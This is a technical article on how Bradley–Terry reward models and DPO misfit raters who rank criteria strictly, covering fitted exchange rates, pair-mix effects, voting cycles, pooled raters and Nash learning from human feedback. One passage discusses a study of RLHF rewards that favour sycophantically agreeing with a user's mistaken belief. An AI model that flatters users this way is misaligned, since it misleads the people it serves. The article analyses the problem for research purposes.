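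The same problem affects any rater whose reliability depends only on the criterion that decides the pair. For example, such a rater might compare two safe answers, one correct and one wrong, with the same unsafe answer. Safety decides both pairs, so the rater picks the safe answer equally often in each, say 95% of the time. Bradley–Terry must then give the two safe answers the same score, which implies that the rater would choose between them at random, even though the rater prefers the correct one.

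The weights 4, 2 and 1 reproduce this rater's order but not the pattern of errors. Used as Bradley–Terry scores, they predict that a safe answer that is wrong and long beats an unsafe one that is correct and short only 73% of the time, while a safe, correct and short answer beats one that fails on everything 99.9% of the time. A rater with strict priorities decides both pairs on safety alone and has no reason to find either harder. Real raters probably do make more mistakes when two answers are nearly equal in accuracy, which would bring them closer to Bradley–Terry on that criterion. But under the priority rule, there is no reason to expect a bigger gap in style to make them less reliable.

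Finite scores also can't represent a rater who never errs. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that an option that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score in the standard model, and describes penalties that keep the estimate finite. Without a penalty, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. The size of the gaps between scores therefore depends on the penalty or on when training stops, not on the rater's choices.

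Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees a Bradley–Terry score. For each prompt, the developer independently draws the preferred answer from one pool and the rejected answer from another, for example by using one generator for good answers and another for bad ones. The score of an answer is then log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are its probabilities in the preferred and rejected pools. Pairs in which someone wrote the preferred answer by editing the rejected one break the independence. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, but data without this independence can still have a Bradley–Terry score. For example, ordinary comparisons by a rater who follows Bradley–Terry exactly have such a score, even though the rater's choice makes the preferred answer depend on the rejected one.

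### What fitting finds when no score is right

When no score can match the rater's probabilities, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove this by grouping together all the comparisons of the same pair. Let p be the probability that raters prefer the first answer, and q the probability that the reward model predicts. The average loss on that pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

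Here H(p) measures how unpredictable the raters' choices are and does not depend on the scores. KL(p ‖ q), the divergence between the two probabilities, is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The total loss is therefore a constant plus the sum of the divergences for all pairs, each weighted by how often the pair occurs in the data. If the network can express a score that matches every probability, minimising the loss recovers those probabilities. Otherwise, it gives the closest fit the network can express, as measured by the weighted divergence.

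The weights can reverse a ranking. In the X, Y, Z example, suppose the data contain X–Y and Y–Z ten times as often as X–Z. The best fit then ranks X first and Z last, and predicts that the rater prefers X to Z 99% of the time, although the rater always chooses Z. If X–Z is instead ten times as common as each of the others, the fit ranks Z first and X last, and is wrong about both X–Y and Y–Z. The rater follows the same rule in both cases, so the rankings differ only because of how often the developer collected each pair. Pair frequencies can similarly determine the exchange rate between criteria when the reward is a weighted sum.

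Collecting more comparisons does not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues tested their result in a simulation with 16 items and a small neural network, using one set of choices generated from a Bradley–Terry model and another that violated the model but had the same closest Bradley–Terry fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley–Terry choices, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the other set, where part of the remaining error came from the model itself. They did not use a priority rule to create the violation, so these figures don't show how large the error would be for a rater who ranks criteria.

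Another simulation used sets of scores that ranked the items identically but spaced them differently. The networks learned the order more accurately from evenly spaced scores, especially with few comparisons, and the advantage was greatest on the pairs whose original scores were closest. If a priority score has many levels and a limited range, differences on the lowest criteria get the smallest gaps, so a reward model will probably get those differences wrong most often.

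## Errors in a reward fitted to priority-based choices

If a rater never trades accuracy for style, the exchange rate between the two in the fitted reward must come from something other than the rater's priorities. A small worked example with invented figures shows where it comes from. Readers can check the figures against the two equations below.

### One rater, three fitted rewards

A rater puts accuracy strictly before style and, through inattention, picks the wrong answer on 10% of pairs. The developer's data contain three types of pair:

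- agreeing pairs, in which one answer is better by one unit of accuracy and one unit of style
- conflict pairs, in which one answer is better by one unit of accuracy and the other by one unit of style
- style-only pairs, in which the answers tie on accuracy and differ by one unit of style

A share p of all pairs differ in accuracy, half of them agreeing and half in conflict. The rest are style-only pairs.

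The developer fits r = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · style with the Bradley–Terry loss. The answer that the rater's rule favours then leads by w₁ + w₂ points in an agreeing pair, w₁ − w₂ in a conflict pair and w₂ in a style-only pair. The rater picks that answer 90% of the time in every case, so the average loss on a pair with lead d changes at the rate σ(d) − 0.9 as d grows. At the best fit, a tiny change in either weight leaves the total loss unchanged. This gives one condition for each weight:

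w₁: (p/2) · [σ(w₁ + w₂) − 0.9] + (p/2) · [σ(w₁ − w₂) − 0.9] = 0

w₂: (p/2) · [σ(w₁ + w₂) − 0.9] − (p/2) · [σ(w₁ − w₂) − 0.9] + (1 − p) · [σ(w₂) − 0.9] = 0

The condition for w₁ simplifies to σ(w₁ + w₂) + σ(w₁ − w₂) = 1.8, so the predicted probabilities for agreeing and conflict pairs must average 90%. The condition for w₂ makes the answer depend on p. Solving the two together gives these weights, along with the probability that each fit assigns to the rater's usual choice:

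| p | w₁ | w₂ | Exchange rate | Agreeing pairs | Conflict pairs | Style-only pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 2.08 | 1.7 | 99.6% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 2.0 | 98.8% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 0.39 | 5.8 | 93.4% | 86.6% | 59.6% |

The rater follows the same rule with the same error rate in every row, and the true probability is 90% in each of the last three columns. No weights can match all three, because that would require a lead of 2.2 points in every pair, and w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ are equal only if w₂ is zero. Training finds the closest fit, and how close a fit is depends on how often each pair occurs, as Pukdee and colleagues proved.

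### An exchange rate set by the data

This rater would not give up a unit of accuracy for any amount of style, but the middle row implies that they would for anything more than two units. The 2.0 comes from fitting a trade-off rule to someone who doesn't use one, and it changes with the mix of pairs the developer collects. As p rises from just above 0 and approaches 1, the exchange rate climbs from about 1.6 without limit.

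The style weight falls as ties on accuracy become rarer. When nine pairs in ten differ in accuracy, the fit predicts that the rater picks the better-written of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, but the rater actually does so 90% of the time. If no pairs tied on accuracy, the style weight would be zero. A developer might then conclude that the rater doesn't care about style, even though the rater uses it whenever two answers are equally accurate.

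The balance between agreeing and conflict pairs matters even more. Suppose that half the pairs are style-only and the other half are agreeing. Weights of 0 for accuracy, the rater's most important criterion, and 2.2 for style then match the rater's choices perfectly. Adding conflict pairs gives accuracy some weight, but in this set-up they must make up about 11% of the pairs that differ in accuracy before the fitted reward favours the more accurate answer in a conflict pair. Real datasets may have too few conflict pairs, because good answers are often good in several ways at once.

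DPO skips the reward model, but its result still depends on the mix of pairs. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The policy has only one adjustable parameter, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the second, the best of the three. With equal numbers of each comparison, it would favour the second.

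Here the error comes from the limits of the policy rather than the raters' rule, but the result again depends on the mix of pairs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a similar case with a mixed group of raters. Raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% swaps the ranking of two others, even with unlimited data.

The worked example assumes that the rater's rule stays the same when the pairs change, but a real rater's rule may shift. *Correlation Conflict and Choice* (1993) examined the prediction that people use more of the information and make more trade-offs when the criteria conflict more. If that prediction is right, adding conflict pairs would change the rater's behaviour as well as the fitted reward, and a developer could not easily separate the two effects.

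### Consistency mistaken for strength of preference

The size of the weights depends mainly on how rarely the rater makes mistakes. With p = 0.5, the exchange rate is 2.0 at any error rate below 50%, but the weights themselves vary widely:

| Rater's error rate | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 2.93 | 1.46 |
| 1% | 7.78 | 3.89 |
| 0.1% | 12.4 | 6.2 |

A careful rater and a careless one with identical priorities therefore seem to differ about fourteenfold in how much they care. If the labels contain no errors, the weights grow until a penalty or the end of training stops them.

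Cleaner labels make the exchange rate less sensitive to the mix of pairs. At a 1% error rate, the three mixes in the first table give 1.9, 2.0 and 2.8. As errors vanish, all three approach 2, the ratio at which the smallest leads, w₁ − w₂ and w₂, grow at the same rate. This limit is no closer to the rater's priorities. It depends on the largest style lead that the developer happened to set against a unit of accuracy. If the conflict pairs had a style lead of three units instead of one, the limit would be 4.

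*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) uses a separate parameter, α, for how consistent choices are. At α = 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen, and the choice approaches certainty as α goes to infinity. A standard reward model has no such parameter, so it has to represent any difference in consistency as a difference in reward.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses the errors that arise when raters are more consistent on some pairs than on others. In the model, the log-odds of a choice are the true difference in reward multiplied by the attention the rater gives the pair, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first answer. Even without such habits, the labels reveal only the product of attention and reward difference. A near 50–50 split may mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a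 way that raters rarely notice.

Xing measured how much a choice reveals about the size of a difference by reanalysing an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 1.4 seconds on average to answer when the difference was largest and 2.2 seconds when there was none. Judging angles is far simpler than judging answers, and slow responses can have other causes, so response times may not work as well for a reward model.

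When choices are more consistent for some pairs than for others, the fitted reward can reverse a ranking. Xing constructed three options, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. The majority favours the better option in every pair, and each pair appears equally often in the data. But the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A about 2.7ε and B about 3.3ε, with C at zero, so it ranks B first.

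A rater who puts accuracy first but finds it hard to check can produce the same numbers. Suppose A is the most accurate answer, while B and C tie on accuracy and B is much better written. The rater often errs when comparing A with B or C, because accuracy decides those comparisons, but seldom errs between B and C, where style decides. With ε = 0.4, the rater picks A over either rival 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The fitted reward still ranks B above A, giving B a predicted win rate of 53% against A.

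A reversal can also affect whole groups of answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study rewards that favour agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They constructed a case with two answers that agree with the user and two that correct them, and chose win rates that no single score per answer can match. The raters favoured agreement by 0.316 in log-odds, averaged over all comparisons between the groups with each answer weighted by how often the language model writes it. But the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the agreeing answers an average score 0.066 lower than the correcting ones.

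This example depends on how one measures a group's preference. The average of 0.316 comes mostly from one pair, in which the agreeing answer wins 98% of the time. With the same weights, agreeing answers win about 48% of the comparisons between the groups, so by that measure the raters slightly favour correction, as the fit does. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the fit keeps the sign of the average log-odds when that average is large enough compared with the fit's errors. They chose the win rates to produce a reversal and did not derive them from a priority rule, so the example shows that such reversals can happen but doesn't show that they are common.

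### Wrong verdicts that a test misses

Developers usually check a reward model by holding back some comparisons and counting how often it scores the rater's chosen answer higher. In the worked example, all three fits have w₁ > w₂ > 0, so they rank every agreeing, conflict and style-only pair as the rater's rule does and match the held-back labels 90% of the time. No reward model could do better, because the remaining 10% are the rater's own mistakes. Testing each fit on the pairs collected for another would not reveal a difference either, since the score is 90% for any mix of these types.

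The fits go wrong on pairs with larger gaps in style. Suppose one answer is better by one unit of accuracy and the other by three units of style. The rater picks the more accurate answer 90% of the time, as before, but the fits predict 6% for p = 0.1, 19% for p = 0.5, and 75% for p = 0.9. The first two fits would match only 10% of the rater's choices on these pairs. The third also fails once the style lead reaches six units.

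A developer could notice the problem earlier by comparing predicted and observed choice rates for each type of pair. In the middle row of the first table, the fit predicts that the rater will choose the better answer in 98.8% of agreeing pairs, but the rater does so in only 90%. This check requires enough pairs of each type and a measure of accuracy and style that doesn't depend on the rater's choices. The overall loss is less helpful because a high loss could also come from an inconsistent rater.

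An older experiment with people also found that a model can predict choices accurately while assuming the wrong rule. Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, fitted a trade-off model to people's choices between apartments and varied the number of apartments to change how they decided. The fitted parameters shifted as the theory predicted. Johnson and Meyer also expected the model's predictions to get worse, but the results did not support this. Participants sometimes chose among several apartments, so the result is only indirect evidence about comparisons between two answers.

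The misfit in real votes on language models may be small. Xing tested whether one score per model could explain votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. After dropping ties and rarely compared models, he had 15,001 votes on 74 model pairs. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, versus an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score was correct. A gap this large would be rare by chance (p = 0.008), but it weakened when he counted ties as half a win for each side.

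The best single score lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, and some of that loss was sampling noise. In the worked example with p = 0.5, the loss is about 0.08 bits, more than 20 times as much. The comparison is loose because the Arena analysis scores models instead of individual answers and pools votes from many people on many prompts. Pooling can create cycles, but it can also average out the disagreements that a priority rule would cause on particular answers, so a small misfit in such data does not show that individual raters trade accuracy for style.

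### What a neural network changes

A neural network is not restricted to a weighted sum, so it seems as if it should fit the rater better. In the worked example, it may not help at all. Suppose accuracy and style each have two levels, low and high, and half of the style-only pairs are at each level of accuracy. A network that can give the four possible answers any scores at all still has to obey this equation:

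lead in the agreeing pair = style lead at low accuracy + lead in the conflict pair + style lead at high accuracy

The agreeing pair compares the worst answer with the best, and the other three leads are the steps between them. To match the rater's choices, all four leads would have to be 2.2 points, but three steps of 2.2 add up to 6.6. The network's best fit is the same as the weighted sum's, with the same wrong probabilities.

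More flexibility helps when the training pairs cover a wider range. If the developer adds conflict pairs with style leads of up to three units, a network can learn to add less reward for each further gain in style. It can then rank the more accurate answer first throughout the range that the rater judged, even where a weighted sum with the old weights would fail, though its predicted probabilities may still be wrong.

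The labels don't determine the score beyond that range. One network's score might level off, so that the more accurate response still scores higher, while another's might rise again when style leads reach five units. Both networks could fit the training pairs equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a reward model learns how to extrapolate beyond the labelled data without any feedback on whether the extrapolation is right.

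Real networks also have to infer the criteria from text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if many preferred answers share a feature, such as detail or a polite tone, a Bradley–Terry reward model may give that feature more weight everywhere, even where it is irrelevant. With a priority rater, many of those preferences could come from pairs that tie on accuracy. Style deserves a large reward in such pairs, but the network may reward it just as much where accuracy should decide. A flexible network could learn the distinction, but it would need enough conflict pairs in its training data.

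### Travel surveys with some respondents removed

Transport researchers have seen fitted exchange rates move in much the same way with real respondents. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, analysed four surveys in which people chose between hypothetical trips. They fitted a linear score with a logistic choice rule, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model. Dividing the weight on time by the weight on money gives the exchange rate between time and money, expressed as the value of an hour of travel.

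Hess and colleagues looked for people who always chose the same option, such as their current means of transport, and called them "non-traders". Their term does not cover everyone who follows a non-trading rule. They also looked for people who always chose by one criterion, such as taking the cheapest trip, and called this lexicographic behaviour. For each group of travellers, the table shows the effect of removing those who always chose the cheapest trip or, in the Australian surveys, the lowest toll. The Australian values are for an hour of slowed-down driving, measured against tolls.

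| Survey and group | Respondents | Always the same option | Always the cheapest or lowest toll | Value of an hour, everyone | Value of an hour, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2,197 | 1% | 16% | 37.92 kroner | 56.12 kroner |
| South Yorkshire, car users | 99 | 63% | 21% | £4.82 | £9.27 |
| South Yorkshire, bus users | 197 | 21% | 27% | £0.96 | £0.83 |
| Australia 1, commuters | 243 | 2% | 12% | A$15.09 | A$18.78 |
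| Australia 1, others | 223 | 8% | 22% | A$12.44 | A$15.52 |
| Australia 2, commuters | 304 | 18% | 41% | A$14.10 | A$15.48 |
| Australia 2, others | 269 | 21% | 48% | A$12.37 | A$14.66 |

The 2004 Danish survey gives the clearest evidence because the trips differed only in time and cost. In that survey, 16% of people always took the cheapest trip and 6% always took the fastest. Removing the fastest-trip group lowered the estimated value of an hour by 25%, to 28.32 kroner, and removing both groups raised it by 17%, to 44.20 kroner. Few people always chose the trip in the same position on the page, and removing them did not change the estimate.

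Someone who always takes the cheapest trip reveals only that an hour is worth less to them than the lowest price offered in the survey. Their choices set no lower limit on that value, which could be half that price or nothing, just as labels on small style gaps set no upper limit on the style advantage a priority rater would turn down. The fitted model still uses one exchange rate for everyone, so these respondents lower its estimate of what an hour is worth. Their choices justify a lower estimate but don't determine how much lower it should be.

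The 1994 South Yorkshire survey asked people to choose 12 times between their current transport and a planned tram. Removing those who always chose the cheapest trip almost doubled the estimated value of an hour for car users, but the new estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimate for bus users fell slightly, which surprised Hess and colleagues. Many car users always chose the car, and some may have been protesting, since many respondents said that construction noise from the tram line had disturbed them.

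In the two Australian surveys, each person made 16 choices between a recent trip and two alternatives with different tolls, running costs and travel times. Far more people always chose the lowest toll in the second survey than in the first. Yet for commuters, removing these people raised the value of an hour of slowed-down driving by only 10% in the second survey, compared with 24% in the first. The share of such people therefore does not predict how much removing them will change the exchange rate between time and money. Some of them may still have traded off other criteria against each other when two trips had the same toll.

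Hess and colleagues also tried keeping everyone in the data and adding a fixed penalty for any toll, however small, so that the score could account for an objection to tolls as such. In the second survey, this raised the value of an hour of slowed-down driving for commuters from A$14.10 to A$25.11, a much larger change than the one produced by removing the people who always chose the lowest toll. In the first survey, some values rose and others fell.

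Inconsistent answers also caused problems. In Denmark, 54% of respondents both refused to pay one price for saving time and accepted a higher one in another choice. Removing them, along with everyone who always chose the same option or followed one criterion, left 545 of the 2,197 respondents. The model then fitted much better, but its estimate for the value of an hour was 37.15 kroner, almost the same as before anyone was removed. Hess and colleagues call this a coincidence, because the estimate had moved widely in both directions as they removed one group at a time.

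Removing respondents does not necessarily bring any of the estimates closer to the truth. Someone who always takes the cheapest trip may be following a strict priority rule, be tired of the survey, or value time at slightly less than the lowest price on offer. Removing that person makes sense if the answers are careless, but if they express a real preference, it biases the sample towards people who care less about money. Hess and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot reliably distinguish these cases using only the choices.

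## Pooling raters who rank the criteria differently

Most training sets combine judgments from many raters, and raters who rank criteria may rank them in different orders. In Scott's survey, for example, the parents who followed a single criterion did not all follow the same one. Fitting one reward to raters with different orders adds an error to those that each rater's rule already causes.

### A split vote that looks like a trade-off

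Suppose 70% of raters put accuracy strictly first, 30% put style strictly first, and nobody makes mistakes. Whenever the two criteria conflict, the more accurate answer gets 70% of the votes, however large the style gap. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives the more accurate answer a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. That lead would fit a rater who mildly prefers the accurate answer and would switch if the other were written well enough, but no rater in this group behaves that way.

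A more flexible reward model doesn't help. An accurate but plain answer wins 70% of the votes against any less accurate but better-written rival. The model would therefore have to give all such rivals the same score, even when every rater prefers one of them to another.

When raters make some mistakes, their pooled labels can look exactly like those of a single rater who trades the criteria off. Suppose each rater breaks their own rule 10% of the time and every lead is one unit. The better answer then gets 90% of the votes when the criteria agree, and the more accurate answer gets 66% when they conflict. Weights of 1.43 for accuracy and 0.77 for style match both figures, giving an exchange rate of 1.9 units of style per unit of accuracy. The fit fails only when the style lead grows. At three units, it predicts that 30% will choose the more accurate answer, but 66% still do.

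How often the minority gets its preferred answer depends on β in the last step of training. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to write either answer in an error-free conflict pair. With β = 1, the trained policy writes the more accurate answer 70% of the time. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call this preference matching and consider it fairer than always writing the majority's choice. With β = 0.1, the policy writes the more accurate answer about 4,800 times as often as the other, so the style-first raters almost never get their preferred answer.

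A 70–30 split can also arise without any stable division between raters. Everyone might be torn and choose the accurate answer 70% of the time, or 40% might firmly prefer it while the rest have no preference and guess at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases.

Asking raters the same question twice can show whether they are stably divided or individually torn. With a 70/30 split, two different raters disagree 42% of the time in both cases, but raters contradict their own earlier answers 42% of the time if everyone is torn and never if the division is stable. A "no preference" button would identify the raters who guess. Saravanan and colleagues tested repeated questioning only on synthetic data, and their proof assumes that raters don't just remember their first answer. Repeated questions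 also don't show whether a stable 70% would reject a style advantage of any size or only the one they saw.

### A majority cycle among consistent raters

Pooling can also create a preference cycle. Three answers have these scores:

| Answer | Accuracy | Safety | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Three raters each put a different criterion first. From best to worst, the accuracy-first rater ranks the answers A, B, C, the safety-first rater ranks them C, A, B, and the style-first rater ranks them B, C, A. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each answer loses to another by majority vote.

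Each rater here has a consistent ranking that a score could represent, unlike a rater who uses a threshold rule, whose own preferences can form a cycle. The cycle here comes entirely from adding up the votes, a problem called the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward can capture a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. The theorem depends only on the votes, so it applies whether or not the raters trade criteria off.

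As with a single rater's cycle, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score when all pairs are equally common. Otherwise, the ranking depends on which pairs the developer samples, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also shows with a three-rater cycle. If the data contain only A–B and B–C pairs, the fit ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although two-thirds of the raters prefer C.

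Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. This can't be true of every group, since three raters with identical rankings never produce a cycle. How often cycles occur in practice depends on how much raters' priorities differ.

### Average win rates and majority votes

The equal scores in the cycle follow from a general result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that at the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals that answer's actual average win rate against answers drawn from the same pool. The fitted scores therefore rank answers by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda score. In the cycle, every answer averages 50%. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each answer,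 but it uses only the pooled vote shares, so it holds whatever rules the raters follow.

An answer can have the highest average vote share without being the majority's choice. In the earlier error-free crowd, 70% of raters put accuracy first and 30% put style first. Suppose they compare three answers, written as (accuracy, style): A (3, 1), B (2, 3) and C (1, 2). The accuracy-first raters rank them A, B, C, and the style-first raters rank them B, C, A. A gets 70% of the votes against each rival. B gets 30% against A and 100% against C, an average of 65%, so the fit ranks A first.

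If we add a paraphrase of C and raters split evenly between the two versions, A's average stays at 70%, but B's rises to 77% because it has another easy opponent. The fit puts B 0.27 points ahead of A and predicts that B beats A 57% of the time, even though raters' preferences haven't changed and 70% still prefer A.

This problem is realistic because language models write many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe one repair, which gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. If C and its paraphrase share the weight of one answer, A returns to first place. However, the result depends on which measure of similarity the developer chooses.

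B's victory violates several requirements that voting theorists impose on fair rules. Xiao and colleagues work out which ones a fitted reward meets, again assuming a separate score for each answer:

| Requirement | Many raters per pair | One rater per pair | Majority verdict per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| If every vote prefers one answer to another, it scores higher (Pareto optimality) | Yes | No | Yes |
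| An answer that most raters rank first comes first (majority consistency) | No | No | Yes |
| An answer that beats every other by majority comes first (Condorcet consistency) | No | Yes | Yes |
| If the majority votes form a complete ranking, the scores follow it (pairwise majority consistency) | No | Yes | Yes |

A reward with fewer free parameters can do worse. Ge and colleagues showed, in a theorem that Halpern and colleagues include, that a reward linear in fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers it. One set of weights has to fit all the pairs, and the weights that fit best overall may get a pair wrong even though every rater agrees on it.

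Whether it is a mistake for B to win depends on the criteria. Average win rates favour widely acceptable answers, and every rater ranks B first or second, while 30% rank A last. If the two criteria were matters of taste, B might be a sensible compromise. But if accuracy means giving the correct dose of a drug, the reward model has ranked B first despite a loss of accuracy that 70% of raters would not accept for any gain on the other criterion.

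### Why one label per pair may help

If standard fitting breaks most of these rules, it is puzzling that RLHF works as well as it does. Xiao and colleagues point out that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. The fit then ranks answers by how many comparisons they win. An answer that wins all its comparisons comes first, and if the labels form a complete ranking, the scores reproduce it.

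That guarantee applies to the labels, which may not reflect the population. In the example with A, B and C, suppose three randomly chosen raters each label one pair. A wins both its comparisons 49% of the time, and B wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time. In the remaining 21%, the labels form a cycle and all three answers get the same score. The fit therefore scores the majority's favourite highest only about half the time. A network that treats similar prompts alike may also average their labels, which would bring back the 70–30 votes that cause the original problem.

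Xiao and colleagues call the benefit of single labels "largely incidental", a result of keeping costs down. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair replace them with the majority label before fitting the reward model. This meets all four requirements in the table if the majority label matches the population's majority preference, which takes more labels. If 70% of the population prefers A to B, a majority of three raters will prefer A 78% of the time, and a majority of nine 90%. Majority labels also record a 70–30 vote and a unanimous one in the same way, so the data used to fit the reward model no longer show that a minority disagreed.

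### The worst-case loss of average utility

The voting requirements ignore how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can lose. Each user in their model has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k · (u(A) − u(B)))

The number k measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. A method's distortion is the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility.

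Methods that learn from votes lose average utility because votes contain little information about how strongly people prefer an option. Suppose 70% of people like A slightly more, by 0.1, and 30% like B much more, by 0.9. B's average utility is higher by 0.2, but if people choose reliably, A wins about 70% of the votes. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that standard fitting can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

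Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

The minimum unavoidable worst-case distortion is about 1.1 for k = 1 and 5 for k = 10. For large k, standard RLHF without a KL penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about k, twice the minimum. If the policy must also stay close to its starting point, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows at least exponentially with k, and it has no limit if the choice of one answer in a pair can depend on the other. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

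These results concern diverse raters in general and don't carry over well to priority rules. A rater who never errs corresponds to an infinite k, where the bounds no longer guarantee anything. A strict priority rater's choices also don't determine the utilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, an unsafe answer that is correct and short has a utility of 0.43 if the weights for safety, correctness and length are 4, 2 and 1. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 produce the same ranking but give that answer a utility of 0.10. An average over such raters therefore depends on numbers that the developer made up.

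### Separate models for hidden groups

Developers can avoid some of this averaging by fitting a separate reward to each group of like-minded raters. When they don't know who belongs to which group, they can infer it from the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO that do this with expectation–maximisation, a method that alternates between two steps:

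1. Using the current model of each group, estimate the probability that each rater belongs to it.
2. Refit each group's model, giving more weight to raters who probably belong to it, and repeat.

If the program already knew both groups' rules and sizes, it would need only a few labels to tell which group a rater probably belongs to. In the 70–30 crowd with 10% errors, a rater who chose the more accurate answer in one conflict pair would be 95% likely to be accuracy-first, and one who chose the better-written answer in two conflict pairs would be 97% likely to be style-first. In practice, the program has to learn the rules and the memberships together, which takes more data.

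The training data must also identify which labels came from the same person. Suppose half the raters in one crowd put accuracy first and rank three answers A, B, C, while the other half put style first and rank them C, B, A. In a second crowd, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both crowds, so it is impossible to distinguish the crowds from anonymous pairwise labels, however many are collected. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves the related result that, without information about who gave each label, no method that minimises an average loss over the data can reliably estimate how much raters' reward differences vary.

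Asking raters to rank three answers would distinguish these crowds, since only two of the six possible rankings occur in the first. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for collecting preferences over three answers, and Raheja and Pochhi call rankings of three or more necessary. "Necessary" seems too strong if the developer can link labels from the same rater. Linked labels would also distinguish the crowds, because everyone in the first who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, compared with a third of such raters in the second. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of rater types under mild conditions.

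These identification results are also about diverse raters in general. Some assume that each rater follows Bradley–Terry, but one allows for raters who always choose the response with the higher weighted sum of criteria. That result could cover strict priority raters if the criteria have only a few levels. The number of groups is a practical obstacle, since three criteria allow 6 priority orders and five allow 120, and differences in raters' thresholds would add more groups.

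Fitting a separate reward to each group removes only the errors caused by pooling. A reward fitted to the accuracy-first group alone still implies an exchange rate between criteria that nobody in the group accepts.

Once the groups have their own rewards, someone must decide which to use. Halpern and colleagues list several options, including showing users more than one answer, matching the policy to a user's stated preference, and sampling from the groups' policies. For the 70–30 crowd, sampling in proportion to group size would give the more accurate answer 70% of the time. If the minority's answers contain dangerous errors, a developer may not want the policy to give them to anyone.

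### Choosing a policy that no other beats

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a trained preference model that takes two answers together and estimates the share of raters who would prefer each. The goal is a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half the votes against those of any other policy. The developer trains the policy toward this goal through self-play, in which it competes against versions of itself, usually with a KL penalty.

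In the three-rater cycle, the solution without a penalty is to give each answer a third of the time. Any other policy wins exactly half the votes against it. When the majorities in a cycle are uneven, the shares are uneven too. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) constructs a case where the solution is to give two of the answers 5/12 of the time each and the third 1/6 of the time. If DPO starts from equal shares, it never reaches that policy for any value of β, because its loss is higher there than at the start.

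The method also handles the paraphrase example better. A beats each of B, C and the paraphrase by 70% to 30%, so the solution is to always write A, however many copies of C exist. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the result in other cases, because small differences between them may affect the votes. On average utility, Gölz and colleagues show that the method's worst case is about k/2 for large k, which matches the unavoidable minimum, even when the policy must stay close to its starting point.

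A preference model takes both answers as input, so it can learn that the vote among priority raters stays at 70–30 however large the style gap becomes, which no single score can represent. It can also represent cycles within one rater. But like a flexible reward model, it needs enough conflict pairs with large style gaps to learn that the split stays constant.

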